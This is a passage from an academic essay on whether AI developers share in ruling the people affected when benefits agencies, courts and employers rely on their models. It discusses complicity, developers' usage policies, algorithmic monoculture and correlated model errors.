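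Her chances should never have depended on which judge she got, and anyone who thinks the 40 judges were bending the statute will welcome the change. A model that leaned towards sympathy would have the opposite effect, and landlords would object. Either way, a company's training of its model would partly settle how far to bend a rule in a hard case, a question on which judges openly disagree. Law schools also give judges shared habits without asking the public, but judges train at different schools, spend years in different kinds of practice and disagree in published opinions, and their disagreements give appeal courts a reason to step in.

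Switching to another developer's model might not restore the disagreement found among people about legal meaning. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) found that people disagreed much more than models did, even across different model families and prompts.

Closeness to the average judge also doesn't show that a model is neutral. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) found that every model tested gave sentences closer to the judges' average than the judges did. If three judges would give two, four and nine years, a model that gives five matches their average exactly. But if judges on average punish this crime too harshly, the model would repeat the mistake in every case.

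### Treatises, dictionaries and experts

A defender of models can reply that courts have always borrowed norms from outsiders. Judges cite treatises, look words up in dictionaries and accept the opinions of doctors and engineers. These outsiders have what Beckman calls epistemic authority, but the court decides what to do with their views, so they don't govern the parties.

The reply works well for Newsom's trampoline case. He published what he had done, so anyone who disagreed could respond, just as they could by citing a different dictionary. The reply would be stronger if judges disclosed the model, the prompt and the answer before deciding, and let the parties comment. A model also has an advantage over an expert witness here, because the claimant's lawyer could run her file again with the dates changed, while a doctor can't repeat an examination with one fact changed and no memory of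 the first.

The comparison is weaker when a party wants to know the reasons behind an answer. A lawyer can ask an expert under oath how she reached her opinion and confront her with what she said in an earlier case. A model will also give reasons if asked, but Posner warned in his lecture at the University of Chicago Law School that these may not be what produced its answer. Experts rationalise too, but they have reputations to lose, and a treatise has a named author who chose each sentence and can be criticised for it. A model carries its developer's name, but probably nobody at the company ever took a view on trampolines or on patients who misremember dates.

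Every reader of a treatise also gets the same text, which was finished before the dispute began. A model's draft applies the law to the parties in the case and proposes who should win, so it is more like a law clerk's work. Clerks draft opinions for many judges, and few people think clerks rule the country. But a clerk works for one judge, who can question the clerk about a doubtful step, and a clerk's odd view of changed dates affects cases in only one courtroom.

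All these safeguards require the parties to know that the judge used a model. Norton worries that AI may tempt judges to rely on material that the parties have no chance to answer. Experts normally give evidence in front of both sides, and judges normally cite the treatises they rely on. Quebec's guidelines are strict about drafting but do not require judges to disclose that they used AI. If the claimant lost her appeal there after a tool had left out the letter, her lawyer could challenge the judge's reasons but might never learn about the tool.

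## Whether the developer shares in rule

A dictionary editor, a law clerk and a contractor that decides claims can all supply part of what goes into an official decision, but only the contractor clearly helps to rule the people whom the decision binds. The argument for counting an AI developer as a co-ruler too has five premises:

1. The adopting institution rules the person whose case it decides.
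2. Model norms settle part of what the institution decides.
3. The developer chose those norms, or left them in place, knowing that institutions use its model for such decisions.
4. The developer keeps control of the norms through updates, access and terms of use.
5. Anyone who knowingly sets part of the content of a binding decision, and keeps control of that content, shares in rule over the person it binds.

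If all five premises are true, the developer shares in rule over that person. Premises 2, 3 and 4 are empirical, so they may be true of one agency's use of a model and false of another's. Premise 5 is a claim about what ruling is, which no evidence about AI could establish. Premise 1 is partly factual, because the agency has the legal power to refuse allowances, but whether using that power amounts to rule depends on one's account of subjection.

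One objection to premise 1 is that some institutions do not rule the people they assess. Employers have little or no rule over applicants they reject, so the argument cannot show that a developer rules those applicants, however much its model influenced the result. But benefits agencies and courts do rule the people whose cases they decide, and employers rule their employees, so the argument still covers many cases.

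### More than a textbook's influence

A developer might object to premise 2 by saying that its model influences decisions only in the way a medical textbook influences diagnoses. Nobody would say that the textbook's author made a diagnosis, even if the doctor would have reached a different one without the book.

But a textbook author never applies the book to a patient. An officer who had read in a textbook that changed dates are suspicious could still find the doctor's letter on page 71 and conclude that the general statement did not fit this claimant. In her case, the model applied the standard to the file, and the officer saw only the result. If the officer would have allowed the claim after reading the whole file, the model's norm settled the decisive point.

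The objection succeeds where officers do their own reading. If officers given summaries decide the same claims in the same way as officers given full files, the model's norms do not determine any of the agency's decisions, and the developer has no more power over claimants than a textbook author would.

### What developers know

Developers choose some of their models' values. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, points out that a team in San Francisco determined the values of Claude, which people use in dozens of countries. Premise 3 also requires the developer to know that institutions use its model to make decisions about people, and a developer may object that it did not foresee this use. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, developers know their models' limitations and common failures but not how customers will actually use them.

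The usage policies that customers must accept make it hard for developers to plead complete ignorance of how their models might be used. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". These areas include employment, legal matters, migration and essential government services. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* also prohibits automated decisions that materially harm people's rights "without human supervision" in areas such as employment, law and social welfare.

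Anthropic's more detailed *Usage Policy* lists eleven high-risk areas, including screening job candidates, determining eligibility for government benefits, determining asylum status, and recommending the outcome of a civil or administrative case. In these areas, a qualified person with authority to change the model's recommendation must "meaningfully review" it before anyone acts on it. The person concerned "must be clearly told that AI was used", but the policy doesn't require telling them which model. Where the law permits, an agency can skip the human review if it grants a benefit in full, but not if it refuses one. Anthropic forbids customers from using Claude to make or suggest sentencing decisions at all, so a court may not use it the way the Wisconsin judge used COMPAS.

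These conditions would do little for the disability claimant. Anthropic exempts "internal drafting, research, summarization, or analysis" that is not itself the final recommendation. The summary in her case made no recommendation, so the agency would probably not have to tell her about it. The exemption is understandable, because without it an office might have to notify people about every memo. But it covers the kind of output that decided her case, and Anthropic evidently considered summaries in this kind of work when it wrote the exemption.

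OpenAI knew more about individual customers when it required them to register their applications. According to its list of past policy changes, it dropped that requirement in November 2022 and relied on monitoring instead. Registering every application may no longer be practical, but a developer could still ask for registration from customers who decide about benefits or asylum. If it chooses not to, it has a weak excuse for not knowing who those customers are.

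The objection still holds in a narrower form. A developer can know that agencies use its model to assess claims without knowing that the model penalises people for changing a date. Premise 5 applies only to someone who *knowingly* sets the content of a decision, so the developer must also know about the norm, or at least have good reason to suspect it. An organisation of disabled people could supply that knowledge by testing the model and sending the developer the results. Anthropic invites reports of inaccurate or biased outputs, so it could not easily claim that nobody had a way to tell it.

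### What developers still control

The usage policies are also evidence for premise 4. Anthropic's earlier *Usage policy update* limited its high-risk requirements to outputs that consumers see. The version that took effect on 12 November 2026 applies them to anyone who uses Claude to make a recommendation in a high-risk area, including an agency whose claimants never see the output. Anthropic changed what all these customers must do by publishing a new text. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that Anthropic used to reserve the right to act when it learned of a violation, and now may limit or end a customer's access when it only suspects one.

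Less is known about enforcement. Anthropic and OpenAI both say they monitor use, and OpenAI lets customers appeal. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes a combination of automated systems and human reviewers. Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's names an employer, agency or court that lost access for letting a model decide without proper review. In its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), Anthropic says it has seen state media outlets and commercial firms use Claude to run fake accounts and news sites, so its monitoring detects some kinds of misuse. An officer who signs refusals without reading them would be much harder to detect, because the developer can see the model's inputs and outputs but not what the officer does next.

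Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best-known test of a developer's terms against a public body. In Abiri's account, the Department of Defense demanded in February 2026 that Anthropic let it use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the department designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued and won in August (ABC News, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). The order by Judge Rita Lin, who is also hearing the Workday case, leaves the Pentagon free to stop using Claude but not to punish Anthropic for refusing its demands, as *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains. A developer can therefore hold a government to unwelcome conditions, at least while the government wants the product.

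Whether a developer shares in rule depends on its ability to set conditions on the use of its model and to change or withdraw the model. A developer that runs its model on its own computers has that ability, whether or not it uses that ability well. Most usage conditions protect people, and if the conditions themselves were the evidence of rule, a developer with no usage policy would look less like a ruler than a careful one.

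A defender of the developer could also argue that the agency has final control because it can switch models. The Pentagon's experience suggests that switching may be slow. According to Abiri, American forces kept using Claude in strikes on Iran after a government-wide ban because it was too deeply integrated into classified systems to remove. A benefits agency's systems are probably simpler, but the agency also has fewer engineers.

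The developer could share the agency's power even if the agency were free to switch developers at any time. A king may be able to dismiss his chancellor at any moment, but until he does, the chancellor helps rule the king's subjects. The threat of dismissal gives the chancellor a reason to please the king, which helps the subjects only if the king knows what the chancellor is doing and objects. Likewise, an agency that has never noticed how the model treats changed dates has no reason to threaten to leave over it.

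### Too many hands

Several parties can alter a model's behaviour before the model reaches an officer. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each organisation in the chain can add its own standing instructions, often without the others' knowledge. If the model then shows a bias, an organisation cannot tell whether the cause is its own instructions, someone else's, or the combination. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, drawing on earlier interviews with engineers, reports that people take responsibility only for the components they directly control. A developer could conclude that nobody controls the norms that reach the claimant, and so nobody besides the agency shares in rule.

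People can share in rule without any of them controlling the whole result. In many countries, two chambers and a president must all approve a bill, so each takes part in making the law though none can pass it alone. The developer's case is harder in one respect, because lawmakers all approve the same text, while the developer, vendor and agency may each add something without seeing the rest. Each seems to share in rule only as far as it knowingly set and still controls part of the content. On that test, the vendor will often have a larger share than the developer, because it knows what the agency does and wrote the instruction to put discrepancies first.

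*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) proposes a similar way of dividing legal responsibility. Each party would be responsible in proportion to how much its intentions, at its stage of the chain, shaped the harmful output. If a vendor strips out a developer's safeguards, the developer's share falls and the vendor's rises. The proposal works well for deliberate changes but less well for the norm about dates, which perhaps nobody intended. Applied strictly, it would leave each party with almost no responsibility for an unintended norm.

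The same work discusses compensation funds, which avoid the problem because no one has to trace the cause. In the United States, a tax on each vaccine dose pays for vaccine injuries, and about 60% of the awards come from settlements in which the government does not find that the vaccine caused the injury. An industry fund could compensate the claimant in the same way, but paying her would not establish who was entitled to decide how a changed date should count.

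### Setting a standard without meaning to rule

The main objection to premise 5 comes from Beckman's account of subjection, because the developer does not claim to regulate claimants. Beckman adds that the democratic ideal does not apply to decisions just because they affect people, or even because they coerce or dominate them. However, Beckman's stated aim is to make the all-subjected principle precise, not to justify it. The definition can therefore show that premise 5 uses "rule" more broadly than Beckman would, but not that the broader use is a mistake.

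The case of the American Medical Association shows why someone might prefer the broader use. The association claimed no authority over injured workers in Pennsylvania, but each new edition of its guide could change their benefits until the state's highest court intervened. If it had known that a new table would end benefits for a group of workers and had published it anyway, it would be strange to say that its focus on medicine meant it had no part in ruling them.

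Premise 5 as stated, though, covers too much. Suppose the editor of an online dictionary knows that judges consult it. She chooses the definition of "landscaping" and can change it whenever she likes. If a judge relies on her entry in an insurance dispute, the editor meets every condition in the premise, but she does not rule the two sides. The judge can read her entry, compare it with other dictionaries and explain in the judgment why it is right, and the losing side can argue that it is wrong.

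The premise therefore needs a further condition, that the institution does not effectively check the content it adopts. With that condition, it seems right. If someone knowingly sets a standard for other people and can change it at will, and the body that enforces it does not effectively check them, they have much of the power that makes unaccountable rulers objectionable. The agency could keep its authority to itself by testing each update before accepting it. The developer would then be closer to the dictionary editor.

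### When the weights are public

A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up most of its control. An agency can run the files on its own computers for years, and the developer cannot update that copy, take it back or see what officers ask it. A licence can forbid some uses, but to enforce it the developer would have to find out about a breach and go to court.

The claimant might get the same summary from a published model as from one the developer runs itself. The model's norm would settle the same point, and the developer might know just as much about it. Only premise 4 would be false for the published model, and it may seem odd for this to decide whether the developer shares in rule when the refusal is the same.

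When an agency holds a model's weights, the developer may resemble a retired legislator. The legislator helped to pass a law that still binds people, and critics can still blame her for it. But she no longer takes part in ruling anyone, because the current members can repeal the law and she cannot. The agency is in the current members' position if it has staff who can retrain the model and knows what needs changing.

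European law partly follows the same idea, since a company that changes a system enough can become its legal provider under the EU's AI Act. But *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cautions that recording an organisation as the owner of a system does not make it responsible for layers it cannot control. This applies more strongly to an agency that rents access to a model than to one that holds the weights, which can at least try to alter the model. Still, a small agency that has the weights but no engineers has little more real control than one that rents. In its case, perhaps nobody can change the standard, which is a bad way to run a benefits system but does not make the developer its ruler.

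### Contributing to a wrong

Someone who rejects the argument for shared rule can still think the developer did something wrong. In *On Complicity and Compromise*, Lepora and Goodin (2013) distinguish people who commit a wrong together from people who contribute to a wrong that someone else commits. The first group are co-principals, whose actions make up the wrong itself. The driver of a getaway car is a co-principal in a bank robbery, along with the people holding the guns. In a summary of the book with the same title (2017), Lepora and Goodin say that each co-principal bears full responsibility for the outcome, shared with the others. Someone who is complicit makes only a secondary, causal contribution, and can be more or less to blame for it.

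Lepora and Goodin hold that knowingly contributing to a wrong is enough for complicity, even if the contributor does not join in or share the wrongdoer's purpose. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a guide to the book, uses examples from technology to show the difference between contributing and joining in. A researcher who improves a facial recognition algorithm may contribute to harm that others do with it. Consultants who customise and install a biometric database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people are co-principals.

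If the agency wronged the claimant by refusing her, the developer of a general-purpose model looks more like the researcher, because it shared no plan with the agency for dealing with claims. How much blame it deserves then depends partly on what Lepora and Goodin call centrality, which is the proportion of the possible ways the wrong could happen, weighted by probability, in which the contribution would be necessary. Suppose a genuine claim like hers has a 6% chance of failing because of how the model treats dates, a 3% chance of failing because an officer is suspicious anyway, and a 1% chance of failing because someone loses the papers. The model's treatment of dates is necessary for 6 of the 10 percentage points, so the centrality of the developer's contribution is 60%. It would be lower if the agency would otherwise have bought a rival model that treats dates the same way.

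Proximity reduces the developer's blame, because the vendor and the officer still had choices to make after the developer had finished. Knowledge matters even more. The guide sets out the whole account as a formula:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility here depends on whether people acted voluntarily and knew both that they were contributing and that the result was wrong. A developer that could not have known about the norm has no responsibility and no blame. One that knew and sold the model anyway still bears some blame under the first half of the formula, even though it does not share an agency's purpose of saving money by refusing genuine claims. Nobody could put real numbers into most of the formula, but it is useful because it separates factors that only reduce blame, such as distance from the harm, from those that remove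 it.

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot later correct a fault in the copies that agencies already have. This makes it less of a co-ruler, but it can also make it more complicit if it knew about the fault beforehand. Lepora and Goodin count an irreversible act as a weightier contribution, because it can lock in what follows. That seems right, since people about to lose control of something dangerous should be especially careful beforehand.

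### Answering for harm and justifying power

The two labels lead to different duties. A complicit developer has to answer for harm. It should explain what it did, stop contributing, correct the model if it can, and perhaps help to compensate the people affected. These duties arise only if somebody committed a wrong. If the claimant was not entitled to the allowance, the agency did not wrong her by refusing it, and on this account the developer has nothing to answer for.

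A developer that shares in rule has to justify its power even if it uses that power well, just as a judge who decides every case correctly still needs a lawful appointment. Suppose a man's claim succeeds because the model is lenient about changed dates. He has suffered no harm, but the same standard applies to him as to the woman who lost, and he could ask what entitles a company to set it.

Complicity and shared rule also require different evidence. To show that the developer was complicit in the refusal of her claim, the claimant has to connect the developer's norm to the harm she suffered, which is difficult if several parties might have caused it. To establish shared rule, she has to show that the developer knowingly controls a standard that the agency applies without checking it. Her lawyer could prove this for claimants in general without knowing which of them would otherwise have succeeded.

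Abiri, drawing on the philosopher Seth Lazar, describes what the duty to justify power might involve. People who design and deploy systems that determine what others can have should give those others reasons good enough for a reasonable person to judge whether that power is legitimate. If explaining every output is impossible, Abiri suggests stable published principles, short letters of explanation in plain language, and a way for people to have a decision reviewed. Neither compensation nor an apology would discharge this duty.

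Publication alone would not be enough either. Abiri's essay on Anthropic's constitution calls the document admirably transparent about the company's intentions but denies that transparency gives it democratic authority. That criticism has force against a developer that shares in rule, but much less against one that is only complicit. A complicit developer owes the claimant a better model and an honest account of what went wrong, but does not have to show that anyone authorised it to govern.

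### Five suppliers compared

Suppose five different suppliers serve the disability agency, so that the premise about the institution's own rule holds in every case.

| Supplier | Settles part of the decision? | Chose the norm, knowing of such uses? | Keeps control? | Most likely position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook author | Only through the reader's judgment | Usually | Not over copies already sold | Adviser |
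| Publisher of open weights | Yes, if officers rely on the output | Sometimes | Hardly at all | Contributor, complicit if it knew of the fault |
| Developer of a general-purpose model supplied online | Yes, if officers rely on the output | Knows of the use, often not of the norm | Yes | Contributor, but a co-ruler if it knows of the norm and the agency does not check |
| Developer of a model customised for the agency | Yes, if officers rely on the output | Usually | Depends on the contract | Often a co-ruler |
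| Contractor that issues decisions itself | Yes, all of it | Yes | Yes, within its contract | Rules on the agency's behalf |

The contractor is the easiest case. It claims the right to decide, under rules that gave it that position, so claimants are its subjects even on Beckman's narrower account. The companies that review treatments for Medicare come close to this case. The government's power to end the contract does not show that such a company has no share in rule, because a civil servant can also lose a job.

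Customising a model makes it much harder for the developer to claim not to have foreseen the use. Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies both allow arrangements with individual customers, and OpenAI says it reviews the partner, the proposed use and the safeguards before granting an exception. Published documents may also be less informative about a customised model. According to Abiri, Anthropic acknowledges that some of its specialised models do not fully fit its constitution, so a claimant could learn little from the constitution about a model built for her agency.

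But customisation can also give the agency more control over the norms. For example, the developer might ask experienced officers to rank sample summaries and train the model on their preferences. If the officers knowingly prefer summaries that put changed dates first, the norm is largely the agency's, and the developer resembles a draftsman following instructions. But if the developer picks the samples, writes the ranking guide and keeps the right to retrain the model, while the agency only accepts delivery, the developer has set the standard for a use it fully understands. It then has as strong a claim to be a co-ruler as any developer that does not issue decisions itself.

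The developer in the original case supplied a general-purpose model through a vendor and may never have known how the model treated changed dates. On the facts so far, the claimant can say that the developer contributed to the refusal of her claim, but not that it was a co-ruler. She would have a much stronger case for calling it a co-ruler if someone had shown the developer the fault, the developer had released its next version without fixing it, and the agency had accepted that version without testing it.

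## When many institutions rely on the same model

An agency that uses a developer's model decides only its own cases, but if hundreds of institutions use that model, a person may face the same norms at the next employer, bank or office. Computer scientists call this algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting one crop everywhere, which lets a single disease ruin every harvest. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan applied the idea to hiring and lending in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). Monoculture matters for indirect subjection because scale may give a developer a power over people that no single institution holds.

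### An arbitrary rule, used once and used everywhere

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the law professor Deborah Hellman set out the best-known moral argument against monoculture in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022). They imagine a manager who interviews only people with purple shoelaces. The rule is arbitrary because it does nothing for the manager's aims, and some good applicants lose the chance of an interview. Creel and Hellman still deny that the rule wrongs these applicants, because an employer has no duty to applicants to pursue its own interests efficiently. Rejecting people because of their race does wrong them, but for reasons other than inefficiency.

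Software can pick up arbitrary rules by accident. If a handful of people in its training data went to Williams College and all happened to be poor employees, it may mark down every Williams graduate. Those graduates can apply elsewhere if only one employer uses the software, but they may lose access to a whole field of work if every employer does. Creel and Hellman think this exclusion needs a justification. Employers could defend an accurate rule as serving their interests, which they can't do for an arbitrary one, though even that defence may not be enough when the harm is great.

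The argument is about hiring and lending, where institutions are largely free to choose their criteria. A benefits agency must apply conditions set by law. The disability claimant is entitled to her allowance if she meets them, so a single arbitrary refusal wrongs her even if only one agency uses the model.

### Ten employers and a thousand applicants

If ten employers each reject 80% of the same applicants and decide independently, an applicant has about an 11% chance (0.8^10) of being rejected by all ten. If the employers all use the same score and threshold, the chance is 80%.

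| | Independent decisions | Same score and threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with no interview | 107 | 800 |
| Applicants with at least one interview | 893 | 200 |
| Interviews in total | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Average rejections per applicant | 8 | 8 |

The employers are equally selective in both cases. The shared score gives ten interviews each to 200 people and none to anyone else.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a measure of this effect, which they call outcome homogenisation. They divide the observed rate of universal rejection by the rate that independent decisions would produce. A result of 1 means there is no more universal rejection than independence predicts. Here the result is 0.8 divided by 0.107, or about 7.5. The measure also depends on how selective the employers are. If each rejected only half the applicants, a shared score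 would give a result of 512, although it would shut out 500 people instead of 800.

The example counts interviews, not jobs. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, monoculture leaves the same number of people without one. Suppose each of the ten employers has 20 vacancies. With a shared score, they all interview the same 200 people, who fill the 200 jobs. With independent decisions, 893 people get an interview, but only 200 get a job, so 800 are left without one in both cases. Even with a shared score, someone turned down by one firm may be hired by the next, since the runner-up for one job may be the best candidate left for another.

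This reply is strong for jobs, although different people may miss out under each system. It doesn't work for benefits, because an agency should grant an allowance to everyone who qualifies, and a fault in a shared model can increase the number of wrongful refusals.

A shared model can also make an appeal less effective. Suppose the agency's summaries omit a crucial letter in 20% of files like the claimant's, and the appeal court misses such letters in 20% of cases for unrelated reasons. Both would miss the letter in only 4% of cases. If the court summarises files with the same model and a similar prompt, that figure could approach 20%, and the appeal would catch very few of the agency's omissions.

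### One vendor and 156 employers

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) is the first large study of monoculture in real hiring. It is based on records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used pymetrics, a vendor that has applicants play online games measuring traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model on the game results of at least 50 people already doing the job.

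Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendations, which is more than independent decisions would produce. In a simulation, applicants had to apply to 25 positions, instead of 10, to bring their chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%. But when the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 of the vendor's models, even the least successful applicant got 52 recommendations. This helps little if someone sends out only five applications and cannot know which models would recommend them.

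For comparison, the researchers used an earlier experiment that had sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies, which screened them using various methods. Rejections there matched what would be expected if the companies decided independently. The contrast is less striking than it looks, because the experimenters had designed the applications to be equally appealing, which removed the differences in quality that would lead competent recruiters to agree. The pymetrics records contain no separate measure of quality, so some of the 4% may have been poor candidates.

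The models in this study were not language models. The vendor produced the pattern by using mostly the same games for every client and keeping each applicant's results for 330 days. A vendor that handles screening on the scale of the 1.1 billion rejected applications mentioned in the Workday case may have more power over the pattern than any developer.

### Whether different developers' models err together

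Buying models from different developers may not solve the problem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models. On one set of questions, each with three wrong answers, two models that both erred gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. The researchers also simulated 20 firms that each ranked CVs with a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been independent.

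Newer models show the same tendency. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means they fail on exactly the same items, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. In a larger group, using models from different companies did not make errors more independent. The correlation was 0.42 among leading models from different companies and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models.

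Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found a small advantage in changing supplier. Among 15 models, the correlation was 0.53 within the same developer's family and 0.46 across families. Chen then gave maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All of them failed on 5.2% of the problems, while the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%. The 5.2% figure rests on just 17 problems, but it suggests that comparing models two at a time understates how often they all fail together. The rate of shared failure matters to an applicant who is counting on the tenth employer to disagree with the other nine.

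People's errors are also correlated, though apparently less than those of models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

Some of this agreement may arise because some questions are hard for every model, just as students who have never met will fail the same hard exam questions. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) allowed for difficulty in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, and the excess agreement in earlier data shrank sharply and sometimes reversed. But they estimated difficulty from what the models got wrong, so a blind spot that all the models share would look like a hard question. Hossain and colleagues partly avoided this by estimating difficulty from a separate group of weaker models. The correlation among the leading models then stayed almost the same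 on one set of questions and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. The models probably share some blind spots, although the size of the effect is uncertain.

Hiring decisions have no agreed correct answers, so these results apply to them only indirectly. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had models from ten developers choose between pairs of invented candidates, both before and after post-training, the later stage in which a developer shapes how its model responds. With post-training, the share of candidates whom at least nine of the ten models usually passed over rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. Most of the increase probably came from the models agreeing more about qualifications, which employers would welcome. But eight of the ten also became less favourable to older candidates. At least nine models usually passed over 20.1% of candidates over 40, compared with 14.5%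 of younger ones.

Presumably no developer set out to disadvantage older workers. The models were small, and the largest commercial ones may behave differently. Still, the experiment suggests that developers working separately can train the same unintended norm into their models. This weakens the reply that an agency can always switch models, because another company's model may have the same norm.

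### Prompts, lotteries and competition

Institutions rarely use a model in exactly the same way, but different thresholds do little to help applicants with low scores. If the ten employers use the same score, and five reject the bottom 70% of applicants while the other five reject the bottom 90%, everyone in the bottom 70% still gets rejected by all ten.

Different prompts could help more, because they can change the score itself. In 2022 experiments, Bommasani and colleagues found that systems built on the same model did not always produce more uniform outcomes, and that much depended on how each system's builders had adapted the model. Hossain and colleagues found that judges prompted in different styles shared as many errors as judges prompted in the same style, but the study varied only the format of the prompts. Replacing a vague criterion such as "a good fit" with a precise one could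 make more difference, because it leaves less to the model's own norms.

Creel and Hellman recommend deliberately randomizing decisions. Suppose one model finds every qualified applicant except Alice, and another finds everyone except Juan. If all employers use the first model, Alice never gets an interview. If each employer picks one of the two at random for each decision, both applicants have a chance of an interview, and the employers lose nothing. Jain, Creel and Wilson go further in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024), proposing lotteries in which people with stronger claims have better odds.

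In the ten-employer example, each employer could interview the top 15% of applicants and fill its remaining places by lot from the next 20%. The share of applicants rejected by all ten would fall from 80% to about 66%. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that fairness requires this, since the best-qualified candidates may have the strongest claim to the jobs. A lottery is easier to defend among candidates whose scores are too close to tell apart, but it would be wrong for disability allowances, which the agency owes to everyone who qualifies.

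Competition among developers may not produce much variety. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models shared few errors with small open-weight ones, but the small models were right only about 66% of the time on the main test, so an employer would have to accept lower accuracy to get that independence. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that two firms can each do better by choosing a more accurate shared algorithm, even though together they would hire better people if each kept its own. A later analysis of a similar market, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), concludes that monoculture poses no grave risk to overall welfare. Even if that is right, the same people could still lose every time.

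Monoculture also has advantages. Hedden and Raghavan argue that discrimination may be easier to find and correct when outcomes depend on one algorithm. Monoculture can also help people who have little time to apply for jobs, because sending many applications gives others less of an advantage. In simulations by Kim and colleagues, sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to find a job when firms ranked people at random, but only about twice as likely when firms all used the same model. If forty agencies use one model and its developer corrects how it treats changed dates, claimants at all forty benefit.

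### A pattern that nobody chose

The developer can correct forty agencies at once, which none of the agencies can do. A single institution can still change the pattern. If one of the ten employers adopted an independent method, the share of applicants rejected by all ten would fall from 80% to 64%, because that employer would interview a fifth of the people the others had rejected. But the other nine would still apply the same standard to those people, and only the developer could change it for all nine at once.

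However, the developer did not decide that everyone should adopt its model. Each employer chose it for its own reasons, perhaps without knowing what the others used, and none intended the combined result. A developer that required its customers to follow the model's scores, or an employers' association that agreed to follow them, would be much closer to making a rule for the whole field.

Widespread use of one model also does not establish every premise of the argument for shared rule. It can strengthen the premises about knowledge and control, since a developer with forty customers hears more complaints than any one of them and can change more decisions. But if ten employers do not rule the applicants they reject, they do not start to rule them by rejecting the same people. Nancy Fraser's broader account of subjection fits better, because a standard used by nearly every employer starts to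 look like a ground rule for getting work. Even then, each employer enforces only its own refusal. Applicants might come closer to being subjects if they all knew they had to write their CVs with one company's model to have a chance of an interview.

The number of institutions that use a model matters more when those institutions already rule people. If the agency and the appeal court use the same model and neither checks it, the claimant cannot take her complaint anywhere that doesn't apply the developer's norm. A developer that knows this and leaves the norm in place has a larger share in ruling her than a developer whose model only the agency uses.

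Evidence that models share errors complicates this conclusion. If several developers' models treat changed dates the same way, no developer can remove the pattern alone, and each can truthfully say that the claimant might also have lost with a rival's model. A public regulator would be better placed to act. Bone and colleagues recommend that central regulators use standard audits to measure how closely different firms' hiring biases match, because a firm that tests only its own system cannot tell whether it rejects the same people as other firms.

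## Whether claims to a say extend to the developer

A regulator can measure how many people a shared norm excludes, but those people may also want to help choose the norm. If an institution governs them, they have a good claim to a say in its rules. It is less clear when, if ever, that claim extends to the values that a developer trained into the institution's model.

### Three positions

The no-transfer position is that an inclusion claim is only against the adopting institution, which must choose a suitable model, adjust it or drop it. The disability claimant can press the agency about changed dates, and the agency can press its suppliers. The developer may owe her other things, such as correcting a fault it knows about, but not a say in its decisions. Andrić's view of borrowed law leads to this position.

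Full transfer is the view that anyone bound by decisions that use a model has a claim to a say in the model's values, as well as a claim against the institution. The best argument for it is that people have the same interest in a standard they must live under whether one organisation wrote and applied it or three companies divided the work. The European judges in the SCHUFA case reasoned similarly about legal protection, although they secured a right to information, not to a say.

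Under conditional transfer, the claim extends to the developer only so far as the institution cannot inspect, change or replace the norm. An agency that can inspect the norm and switch to another supplier loses little by being unable to retrain the model, but switching is of little use without inspection. So an institution controls a norm if it can find the norm and then either change it or replace the model. Otherwise, the claim passes to whoever can change the norm, which may be the vendor. The claim covers only that norm, so a woman with a complaint about changed dates gets no say in unrelated behavior, such as how the model writes poetry.

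This position could reward incompetence. An agency might dismiss its engineers and then tell claimants to complain to the developer. To prevent that, the claim against the agency has to continue alongside any claim against the developer, and "cannot" has to mean that the agency could not do it with a reasonable amount of time and money. An agency that could have compared summaries of altered files in a week but never did has neglected a power it had.

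Conditional transfer therefore depends on whether the institution could check the norm, whereas the test for shared rule depends on whether it does. Suppose the developer knows about the fault, and the agency could easily test for it but never does. The developer may then share in ruling the claimant, yet under conditional transfer she must still take her claim to the agency. That seems acceptable if she and her fellow citizens can make the agency use its power to test, but it is harder to accept for people who cannot.

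### Four people

| Person | Does the institution rule them? | Do they have a vote in the state concerned? | Can the institution control the norm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen claiming a benefit | Yes | Yes | If it has staff to test the model and another supplier |
| Job applicant | Hardly | Usually, on employment law | A large employer can, a small one rarely |
| Asylum claimant | Yes | No | A large ministry probably can |
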